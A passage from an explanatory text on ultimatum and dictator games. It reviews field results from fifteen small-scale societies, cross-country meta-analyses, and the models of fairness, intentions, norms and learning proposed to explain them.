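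### Fifteen small societies

To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, Henrich and eleven other field researchers ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries. The societies included foragers, herders and small farmers. In all, 564 pairs played, for pies worth at least a day's wages. The team first published its results in 2001, and the table shows some of the fuller figures from 2005.

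| Society | Country | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 57% | 50% | Not tested with real offers |
| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Achuar | Ecuador | 43% | 50% | 2 of 15 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
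| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Proposers did not generally offer the minimum in any society. But responders in about half the societies roughly matched the standard prediction. Some of those groups received few low offers, so their behaviour is weak evidence. The Tsimane are better evidence, because 47 percent of their offers were for 30 percent of the pie or less, and responders accepted all of these.

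Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, which students almost never do, and responders refused those offers about as often as low ones. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, connect this with gift-giving in New Guinea, where accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and creates a debt that the giver can call in later.

The researchers suggest that people who face an unfamiliar game look for something similar in their own lives. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share, and Aché proposers offered nearly half without any threat of rejection. The Hadza also share meat, but reluctantly, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak it into their shelters. Hadza proposers made low offers, and responders often refused them.

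These comparisons are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results. If the Hadza had been generous, their extensive meat-sharing could have explained that equally well.

### Generosity or caution?

Where the data allowed it, Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned proposers the most money, given how often responders in their society refused. The average offer was above this amount in every group tested, and clearly above it in about half. Hadza proposers came close to maximising their earnings.

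Dislike of risk probably does not explain the rest. For it to explain the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe, a proposer would have to be as happy with four cents for certain as with an even chance of keeping $9. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly in two societies, the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania. People in both tended to like risk, and their attitudes did not predict their offers.

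Proposers may instead have been unsure which offers responders would refuse and assumed the worst. In six groups, the average offer was just above what a very pessimistic proposer would have chosen, which makes the high offers easier to reconcile with selfishness.

Dictator games remove that fear, but the researchers ran them in only three of the societies:

| Society | Average dictator gift | Average ultimatum offer |
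|---|---|---|
| Orma (Kenya) | 31% | 44% |
| Hadza | 20% | 33% |
| Tsimane | 32% | 37% |

Few or no dictators kept everything, although that is the most common choice among students. Among the Tsimane, the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers is only five percentage points, much smaller than at Iowa. Tsimane responders rejected no offers, so proposers there may have had little reason to fear rejection.

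### Markets and cooperation

Two features of economic life helped to predict a society's average offer. One was how much people gain from working with others outside their immediate family. The Lamalera, who hunt whales in large boats, ranked highest. The other was an index of market integration, which combined how often people buy and sell with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their political organisation. Henrich and colleagues' regression gives

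average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation score + 1.2 × market index.

Together, the two measures explained 47 percent of the variation between societies. The 2001 report gave a figure of 68 percent, based on a simpler market ranking and slightly different data.

The researchers suggest that people who often trade learn general rules for dealing with strangers, and the ultimatum game calls for such rules. But they acknowledge that they could not establish whether people learn these rules by trading or whether people who already treat strangers fairly find it easier to trade.

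The formula also misses some large differences. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, had the same cooperation score and nearly the same market index, so the formula predicts offers of about 31 percent for both, but the Achuar offered 43 percent and the Quichua 25. The two groups often intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, so their proposers faced the same chance of rejection. Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, point out that the Achuar and Aché made nearly even offers despite living in small groups with little market integration.

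### Weaknesses in the measures and the fieldwork

The scores are rather subjective. At a meeting, the field researchers stood in a line and compared the society each had studied with those of their neighbours, changing places until nobody needed to move. They did this before analysing the data, but people who have run an experiment often have some idea of how it came out. The ranking for political complexity was better checked, because Henrich, who knew the results, and an outside expert, who did not, produced very similar rankings.

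People who traded more mostly did not offer more than their neighbours, although they might be expected to if trading teaches people to make fair offers. Working for wages was not significantly related to ultimatum offers in six societies, but it was among the Orma. Offers differed between Tsimane villages, but distance from the nearest market town did not explain the differences. Markets could still explain fair offers if a norm spreads through a whole community, including people who rarely trade, but the evidence for that explanation would then come from comparing a small number of societies.

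A second round of fieldwork, published in 2010, replaced the rankings with a more objective measure of market integration, the share of its calories that a household bought. Greater market integration was again associated with larger offers, in dictator as well as ultimatum games. The new measure answers the complaint that the rankings were subjective, but the association still does not show that markets caused the generosity.

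Field conditions varied too. Some researchers gathered all the players in one place, while others went from house to house. The experimenter in Lamalera had players divide packets of cigarettes, to avoid any appearance of gambling, and made up the offers that responders faced. Many players also knew the experimenter well and expected to see them again.

These differences cannot explain all of the variation in offers, because Henrich used the same procedure with three groups and found average offers of 26 percent among the Machiguenga, 34 percent among the Mapuche and 48 percent in Los Angeles. The Aché result is more doubtful. To help players understand the game, the experimenter compared it to the way the Aché share the fat of hunted animals. Henrich and colleagues then explained the high offers by suggesting that the players thought of the money as meat. If they did, the experimenter's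 comparison may have given them the idea.

### Pooling the experiments

In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 sets of ultimatum game results. They found no significant differences between regions in what proposers offered, but responders' behaviour did differ. However, they grouped countries by continent, which could easily hide differences between countries. A single average for South America would also hide the 18-point gap between the Achuar and Quichua.

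In *Social preferences across different populations*, François Cochard and colleagues pooled the average offers from many experiments to test the fairness hypothesis, that offers in the two games should be alike. They left out games that used imaginary money, had players earn their roles, or offered less than $4 to divide. They measured economic development in three ways. The table gives their predictions for the least and most developed countries in the data, using a measure based on income, poverty and the United Nations' human development index.

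| Experiments | Development | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Lowest | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 |
| All | Highest | 38.3% | 20.6% | 17.7 |
| Laboratory only | Lowest | 44.0% | 29.9% | 14.2 |
| Laboratory only | Highest | 38.2% | 20.2% | 17.9 |
| Field only | Lowest | 40.7% | 36.1% | 4.6 |
| Field only | Highest | 34.8% | 26.5% | 8.3 |

With all the experiments combined, the gap was not significant in the least developed country but was highly significant in the most developed one. The gap changed mainly because dictators gave much less in richer countries.

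The test statistic for the six-point gap implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 13 points, so the true gap could be as large as the one among the Hadza or Orma. The result therefore does not show that fairness alone explains offers in poor countries.

The contrast between rich and poor countries also depends heavily on the kind of experiment. Most laboratory studies took place in richer countries, and nearly all used students. When Cochard and colleagues allowed for the difference between laboratory and field, the gap widened significantly with development on only one of their three measures. In the laboratory data, they rejected the fairness hypothesis at every level of development. They warn that too few laboratory experiments come from poor countries to draw a firm conclusion.

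They also argue that people in less developed countries are fairer, but this depends on an unusual definition. They treat the average ultimatum offer as the local standard of fairness and call dictators fair if they give at least that much. By this definition, a society where everyone gives 10 percent in both games is fairer than one where proposers offer half and dictators give 40 percent.

### Do dictators in poorer societies give more?

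The finding that dictators give less in developed countries matches Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis. Markets usually grow as countries develop, so the finding seems to contradict Henrich and colleagues, who found larger gifts in societies with more market integration.

Both findings can be right because they come from different comparisons. Henrich and colleagues mainly compared small societies with one another, while the meta-analyses compared people in such societies with people in rich countries, mostly students. Gifts could rise with market integration among villagers even if students give less than most villagers do.

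The three dictator games from the first round of fieldwork show how this might work. The Hadza had the lowest market score of the three societies and gave the least, as Henrich and colleagues would expect. The Orma and Tsimane gave slightly more than the 20 to 30 percent that is typical of students, as Engel would expect. But three societies are too few to establish a trend, and the Tsimane gave as much as the Orma despite a far lower market score.

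If students give little because they are students, other adults in rich countries should give more. In the 2010 fieldwork, adults from a small town in Missouri gave close to half on average in the dictator game, more than people in any of the other societies.

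## Theories that try to explain the offers

Markets and culture may help explain why average offers differ between societies, but not why a particular person offers half, refuses $2 or gives a stranger $3. Economists have proposed several theories of what such a person wants or how they learn what to do. It is easier to invent a motive that fits one game than to find one that fits all four of these findings: most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent, responders often reject low offers, many dictators give something less than half, and both sides behave differently in the impunity game, where a refusal cannot hurt the proposer. In Bolton and Zwick's version of the impunity game, proposers ended up taking the larger share every time and nobody refused.

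### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt keep the assumption that people reason well and change only what they want. In their model, some people care only about their own money, and others also dislike inequality between themselves and the other players. With two players, the utility of player *i* is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *α*ᵢ × max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *β*ᵢ × max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where *x*ᵢ is the player's own money and *x*ⱼ is the other player's. The number *α*, often called envy, measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other. The number *β*, often called guilt, measures how much they dislike having more.

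Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than *α*. Someone with a *β* of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer player. Someone with a *β* of 1 would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on *α*, which measures envy. A person with an *α* of 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer player lose $1.25.

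Now suppose a proposer offers a share *s* of the pie, and *s* is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 1 − *s*, so the gap between them is 1 − 2*s*. If the responder refuses, both get nothing and the responder's utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts if

*s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ *α* / (1 + 2*α*).

The minimum acceptable share is zero for someone without envy, 25 percent if *α* is 0.5, a third if *α* is 1, and 44 percent if *α* is 4. It never reaches half, so nobody in the model rejects an equal split. Nobody rejects a larger share either, because *β* is too small to make it worse than nothing. The model therefore cannot explain why some Au and Gnau responders in New Guinea refused offers above half.

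A dictator who gives *s* has a utility of

(1 − *s*) − *β*(1 − 2*s*) = 1 − *β* + (2*β* − 1)*s*.

If *β* is more than one half, the dictator's utility rises with the size of the gift until the split is equal, so the dictator gives half. If *β* is less than one half, any gift lowers the dictator's utility, so the dictator gives nothing. Only someone whose *β* is exactly one half might give $3 out of $10, and that person would be just as happy to give any other amount up to $5.

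In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled 289 estimates of the two numbers from 40 articles and found a mean *α* of 0.467 and a mean *β* of 0.331. The means were 0.426 and 0.290 in an earlier version with fewer articles, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022). A responder with the average *α* would reject anything below 24 percent of the pie (23 percent with the earlier figure), which is realistic. A dictator with the average *β* would give nothing, because even the top of the 95 percent interval for the mean, 0.396, is below one half.

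The model allows *α* and *β* to differ from person to person, so averages leave out a lot. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt suggested a population in which *α* is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for the other 10 percent. They set *β* at 0 for 30 percent, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent.

We can use these figures to predict what happens in each game. Suppose proposers know how responders vary. Since 90 percent of responders would accept a third of the pie, a selfish proposer does best by offering a third, which earns him 60 percent of the pie on average. A proposer with a *β* of 0.25 gets slightly more utility from offering 44 percent, and one with a *β* of 0.6 offers half.

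| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers of 40 to 50% | 70% | 71% (875 pooled offers) |
| Ultimatum offers below 20% | 0% | 3.8% (same offers) |
| Ultimatum offers rejected | 3% | 9 to 17% (Slovak Republic, depending on the pie) |
| Dictators who give nothing | 60% | 21% (Iowa, $10) |
| Dictators who give something less than half | 0% | 58% (Iowa, $10) |
| Dictators who give half | 40% | 21% (Iowa, $10) |
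| Impunity proposers who choose the equal split | 40% | 0% (Bolton and Zwick, last five rounds) |

The model fits ultimatum offers well, which is unsurprising because Fehr and Schmidt chose the figures to fit ultimatum games. It predicts too few rejections because its proposers know the odds of rejection too well to offer less than a third. In the dictator game, it predicts a plausible average gift of 20 percent, but that average combines people who give half with people who give nothing, and most of the Iowa dictators gave some other amount.

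These figures fail even more clearly in the impunity game. The model correctly predicts that responders will not refuse, since refusing would cost them money and leave them further behind. But a proposer with a *β* of 0.6 should choose the equal split in every version of Bolton and Zwick's game, and none of the ten proposers did so in the last five rounds. If 40 percent of people had a *β* of 0.6, the chance of finding none of them in a group of ten would be about six in a thousand.

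### Caring about one's share

Fehr and Schmidt recognised that some dictators' guilt may grow faster as the gap widens. Suppose the loss from guilt is *b* times the square of the gap, with the gap measured as a share of the pie. The best gift is then 1/2 − 1/(8*b*) of the pie, or nothing if that is negative. A dictator with a *b* of 0.625 gives 30 percent. Each dollar given away relieves less guilt than the one before, so the dictator stops before half.

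Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. In a two-player game, relative standing can be the player's share of all the money paid out. One simple function of this kind is

*V* = *k* × *m* − ½(*σ* − ½)²,

where *m* is the player's own money as a fraction of the pie, *σ* is their share of the money paid out, and *k* is how much they care about money compared with equality. If neither player gets anything, their shares count as equal.

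A dictator with this function keeps 1/2 + *k* of the pie, so one with a *k* of 0.2 keeps 70 percent and gives 30 percent. As a responder, the same person would reject offers below 21 percent. A single value of *k* therefore produces both a realistic gift and a realistic rejection threshold, which no pair of parameter values in the linear model can do except in the knife-edge case. The function also explains why someone who gives nothing as a dictator might still reject a low offer. A person with a *k* of 0.5 would keep everything as a dictator but refuse anything under 13 percent as a responder.

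The impunity game is also easier to explain this way, though not completely. A proposer with a *k* of 0.2 prefers $2.20 for themselves and $1.80 for the other player to an equal split of $4, because such a small inequality hardly matters to them. The same proposer would still choose $3.40 and $0.60 over an equal split, but would prefer the equal split to $3.80 and $0.20. All ten of Bolton and Zwick's proposers took the $3.80, which would require each of them to have a *k* above 0.225. Proposers like that would give less than 27.5 percent as dictators, which does not seem to match the behavior of the students at Iowa well.

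Larger pies are another problem for the theory. If *k* grows in proportion to the pie, someone who gives 30 percent of $5 should give only 10 percent of $10, but the Iowa dictators gave about the same proportion of both. Adjusting the curve can account for this, but every adjustment makes the theory harder to test.

List's taking game is a problem for both the linear and the curved versions, because they assume that people judge a division only by how much each player ends up with.

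### Kind and unkind intentions

Players may care about each other's intentions as well as the final division. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, and that they do less of both as the cost rises. In this theory, a responder who refuses $1 out of $10 is punishing an unkind proposer.

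To model intentions, a theorist has to make a player's utility depend on beliefs as well as actions. Rabin illustrates this with two people who each choose between the opera and a boxing match. Both would rather go together, but the first prefers opera and the second prefers boxing. Suppose the first person expects the second to choose boxing. If the second seems to expect company there, the choice is harmless, and the first person is happy to come along. If the second chooses boxing while expecting the first to be at the opera, the second is giving up their own enjoyment to spoil the first person's. The first person may then be angry enough to stay at the opera. The second person's action is the same in both cases and only the beliefs differ, so no utility function based on actions alone can describe both reactions.

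In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher directly tested whether the proposer's intentions affect responders' decisions. The proposer had 10 points to divide and could either keep 8 and offer 2 or choose a single alternative, which varied. Responders rejected the 8/2 split about 44 percent of the time when the alternative was 5/5, 27 percent when it was to keep 2 and offer 8, 18 percent when it was also 8/2 (so the proposer had no real choice), and 9 percent when it was to keep all 10.

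A responder who cared only about the final division would treat the 8/2 split the same way every time, since the payoffs from accepting it and from refusing it never changed. The large differences show that most rejections depend on what else the proposer could have done. Inequality may still matter, because nearly a fifth of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) cites studies in which responders rejected fewer low offers when they knew that a computer had generated them. Responders also rejected offers less often when only the proposer knew the size of the pie, probably because they could not tell whether a small offer was unfair.

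Theories based on intentions explain the impunity game well. A responder who wants to punish the proposer has no reason to refuse an offer, because refusing does not reduce the proposer's payoff. The proposer has no kindness to return, and so takes the larger share. But the same reasoning predicts that dictators will give nothing, since recipients cannot treat them kindly or unkindly. These theories therefore need another motive to explain why dictators give.

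Rotemberg's explanation assumes that most people are at least slightly altruistic and get angry with anyone who proves less altruistic than some minimum. In this model, altruism accounts for gifts in the dictator game, and anger accounts for rejections in the ultimatum game. Rotemberg argues that the model explains the many equal offers with more plausible assumptions about preferences than the inequality models need.

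### Following a norm, or looking as if one does

Dictators may also give because they think a decent person in their position would. This is hard to test if researchers infer the norm from the gifts it is meant to explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber measured the norm separately. They described a game to people who were not playing it, asked them to rate how socially appropriate each choice would be, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. The payment gave raters a reason to report what they thought others believed, even if they disagreed.

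Eckel and Gintis report that these ratings changed from game to game in ways consistent with how people played. This could explain the taking results, because a norm, unlike a fixed dislike of inequality, can change when the options change.

Someone might follow a norm only to make a good impression. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim tested this in 2009 with a dictator game in which a computer sometimes overruled the dictator and imposed a very small gift or none. The recipient saw the result but not whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it. As the chance of being overruled rose, more dictators chose the amount the computer might have imposed, and fewer gave half. They were no less concerned about inequality than before, but the recipient could now attribute a small gift to the computer.

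Concern for image explains why half is such a popular gift. Giving 45 percent costs almost as much as giving half but may not look fair, so dictators who want credit for fairness have a reason to give half. This concern does not explain every gift, since some dictators gave even in double-blind games.

Norms also only partly explain rejections. A responder may reject an offer because the proposer has broken a norm, but only if the responder wants to enforce the norm at their own expense. Norms combined with a wish to punish can account for all four findings, but they can also account for almost any other result unless researchers measure the norm before they see how people play.

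### Learning slowly to accept

People may care only about money but not yet have learned how to get the most of it. Gale and colleagues based computer calculations on this idea and found that offers often settled a little above 20 percent. They explain the mechanism with a smaller game. The proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder always accepts the high offer but may refuse the low one, in which case both get nothing.

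Let *x* be the share of proposers who make the high offer and *y* the share of responders who would accept the low one. If people gradually switch to whatever earns more, then

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*)

rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*).

The high offer earns a proposer 2, and the low offer earns 3*y* on average, so proposers move towards the high offer as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept the low one. Responders always have some reason to move towards acceptance, but the last term in their equation, 1 − *x*, is the share of proposers who make low offers. As low offers disappear, a responder who would refuse them loses almost nothing, and responders almost stop learning.

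What happens next depends on how often each side makes mistakes. If some responders misread the situation and choose at random, they push the population towards an even mix of acceptance and refusal. A low offer then earns proposers 1.5 on average, so they stay with the high offer. Mistakes by proposers have the opposite effect, because responders who receive low offers learn to accept them. In this small game, high offers can survive only if responders make mistakes more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers.

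Responders may well be more careless when proposers offer them little, because they have little to lose. When Gale and colleagues made carelessness depend on the money at stake, the full game settled on an offer of 9 units out of 40 under all 16 combinations of settings they listed. They did not want readers to remember the paper for that number, because other assumptions about mistakes produce other offers.

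Alvin Roth and Ido Erev got a similar result from a simpler rule. Each player gives every action a weight, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights, and adds any money earned to the weight of the action that earned it. Suppose a responder starts with a weight of 10 on accepting $1 and 10 on refusing it. Accepting once raises the first weight to 11, so the chance of accepting next time is only 52 percent. If a proposer starts with a weight of 10 on offering $1 and 10 on offering $5, one accepted offer of $5 raises the chance of repeating it to 60 percent. The proposer may therefore stop making low offers long before the responder learns to accept them.

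Learning explains why proposers often come close to the offer with the highest expected earnings, and why experience changed behaviour in the two-round London experiment of 1985. It also helps explain a puzzling result from another game, Best Shot, in which two players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits both. In a simplified version, if the first player contributes little, the second can either contribute, which gives the first player 3.7 and the second 0.4, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The second player's choice is much like responding to an ultimatum offer of 10 percent. Anyone with an *α* above about 0.12 should refuse, yet players in the full game ended up close to the subgame perfect equilibrium. Gale and colleagues suggest that learning is much more likely to lead to that equilibrium in Best Shot than in the ultimatum game, because contributing more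 is worthwhile for the first player only if they are almost certain of a refusal.

They also doubt that what people say about fairness explains their behaviour. In an earlier bargaining experiment, Binmore and others steered randomly chosen groups towards different equilibria. Afterwards, the typical player in each group said that a fair division was roughly the one the group had ended up with.

The evidence from repeated ultimatum games is less favourable. In Gale and colleagues' model, rejections almost vanish once play settles down, so if the model is right, rejections in the later rounds of real experiments must come from people who are still learning. But in the 2011 analysis cited by Güth and Kocher, responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience, the opposite of what the model predicts. Eckel and Gintis describe an experiment in France and Romania in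 which responders' minimum acceptable offers also rose slightly over the rounds.

When Glenn Harrison and Kevin McCabe arranged for people to face unusually low offers, responders lowered the minimum they would accept. Learning theorists would predict this, since frequent low offers make refusal expensive. Eckel and Gintis instead think the players were learning which offers counted as normal. They add that people may tire of giving up money for fairness round after round, so even a steady fall in rejections would not prove that they had been confused at the start.

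The impunity game separates these explanations better. Refusing $2 costs a responder $2 in both games, but the proposer also loses money only in the ultimatum game. People who are slowly learning to earn more should therefore make this mistake about equally often in both. At Utrecht, responders refused unfair offers about five times as often in the ultimatum game as in the impunity game. Slow learning cannot explain that gap unless people bring different habits to the two games.

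Gale and colleagues think that people bring habits into the laboratory. Real bargaining usually involves reputations, other possible partners and more equal power, so refusing a poor offer is often sensible. A student may refuse one in the laboratory too, without noticing that these reasons no longer apply. This would explain rejections in the first round, and perhaps some of the giving in dictator games. However, most of the explanation then comes from norms learned outside the laboratory, not from learning within it.

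### Did Fehr and Schmidt fit their model too freely?

Binmore was also one of the main critics of the inequality model, along with Avner Shaked, his co-author on the 1985 experiment. Shaked objects to how Fehr and Schmidt assigned values of *β* to the population in their 1999 paper (*On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, 2006). An offer of half shows only that a proposer's *β* is at least 0.5. It could be 0.55 or 0.95, but Fehr and Schmidt gave all such proposers, 40 percent of the population, a *β* of 0.6.

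The choice mattered in the other games that Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain. In one, players contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish those who contribute little. Their explanation works only if the punishers have a *β* of at least 0.6. In another, several responders compete for one offer, and the explanation requires enough people with a *β* below about 0.83. Shaked also points out that the ultimatum data did not show whether the same people had high *α* and high *β*, and that Fehr and Schmidt added this link when they turned to the game with punishment. He argues that researchers cannot claim a model explains an experiment if they adjusted the model to fit it.

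Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the episode as a case study to argue that the whole field needed higher standards. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found the only population that fitted the ultimatum data. They had described their comparison with other games as a "rather crude" first test and had called for better tests.

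Critics also complained that Fehr and Schmidt changed the assumed population in three later papers on employment and other contracts. In those papers, 60 percent of people feel no envy or guilt, and 40 percent have an *α* of 2 and a *β* of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt answered that they made the change to simplify the mathematics and used the same figures in all three papers. But in the ultimatum game, those figures mean that a selfish proposer earns about 60 percent of the pie on average whether they offer almost nothing or 40 percent. A tiny change in the assumptions could therefore switch the predicted offer from 40 percent to almost nothing.

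Binmore and Shaked favour the view that an experiment's setting triggers a social norm, which survives if it is close to a Nash equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt objected that every division is a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game, so a theorist who can choose the norm after seeing the results can explain any of them. The inequality model at least predicts that no proposer will offer more than half, and that the responder will get everything when several proposers compete.

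Eckel and Gintis defended the model by comparing the 1999 figures with four later sets of estimates. Most were close to those figures on average, although a representative Dutch sample had much higher envy (*α*) and guilt (*β*). The estimate of *α* was significantly above zero in all four sets, while the results for *β* varied more. In a short rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims.

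Shaked is right that the 1999 comparison was not an independent test. Nunnari and Pozzi's later estimates are better evidence, and they partly support Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. The mean *β* in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population was 0.315, close to Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimate of 0.331, but the mean *α* was 0.85, nearly twice the pooled estimate. The estimates gave less support to other assumptions. About 40 percent of the *α* estimates were zero or negative, and *α* was larger than *β* in only 57 of 140 pairs.

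Estimates of *α* were also higher when they came from games against another player than from individual choices about how to divide money. A fixed dislike of having less should produce the same estimate in both settings. A wish to punish someone for a mean offer could explain the difference, because in an individual choice there is nobody to punish.

But Shaked overstates how flexible the theory is when he says it is compatible with nearly all behaviour. No choice of *α* and *β* within Fehr and Schmidt's limits makes a gift of 30 percent better than every other, or makes anyone refuse money in the impunity game. In these simple games, the linear model's main weakness is that some of its definite predictions are wrong.

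Levine's model in *Behavioral Mechanism Design as a Benchmark for Experimental Studies* is less open to the charge of fitting too freely. It has selfish players, players who choose at random, and ethical players who do their part for the common good up to a certain cost. Levine sets its parameters using gifts in dictator games and data on attitudes to risk, then applies them unchanged to fifteen other experiments, including ultimatum games, and reports a good match.

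### Envy, morality and two kinds of rejecter

Many people would say they reject low offers on principle. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) ask whether people reject offers out of moral principle or because they dislike falling behind. They add a third number, *κ*, to the inequality model to measure how much weight a person gives to the question "what if everyone acted as I do?", an idea associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant. They mostly leave out guilt because an earlier experiment had found none on average.

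In this version of the game, each player chooses an offer and a minimum acceptable offer before learning which role they will have. A player who would reject their own offer can see that nobody would reach a deal if everybody did the same. Moral concern therefore discourages players from demanding more than they would offer.

If money has a constant value and the player's own offer is at least as high as their minimum, the minimum acceptable share is

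*α* / (1 − *κ* + 2*α*).

When *κ* is zero, meaning the person has no moral concern, this minimum is the same as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Without envy, the minimum is zero for any *κ* below 1. So in this model envy, which Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call spite, is necessary and sufficient for rejecting a positive offer. But morality strengthens its effect, because a moral person gives less weight to the money they would lose by refusing. For example, someone with an *α* of 0.2 rejects offers below 14 percent if *κ* is zero and below 22 percent if *κ* is 0.5.

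Moral concern can also lead dictators to give moderate amounts if each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. For example, if people value money at its square root, a dictator with a *κ* of 0.65 gives about 30 percent.

This helps to explain an awkward finding from a 2014 study by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, that some people who reject low offers give generously as dictators while others give nothing. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used estimates of people's preferences from a separate experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger to predict how those people would play. Two of the three estimated types would reject some positive offers, and of these, one would give a substantial share as a dictator and the other would give nothing. These two types had similar levels of moral concern and differed mainly in how they felt about other people's payoffs.

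The predicted gifts and minimum acceptable offers were lower than those in real experiments, especially the minimum offers, so the model matches the pattern but not the amounts. It also leaves out reactions to kind or unkind intentions. The proof that only spite can cause rejections therefore covers only the motives in the model. A responder who wants to punish a greedy proposer may have no spite towards anyone else. In Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, responders rejected the same 8/2 split almost five times as often when the proposer could have split the money equally as when the only alternative was to keep it all. Neither *α* nor *κ* can explain that difference, because neither depends on what else the proposer could have offered.
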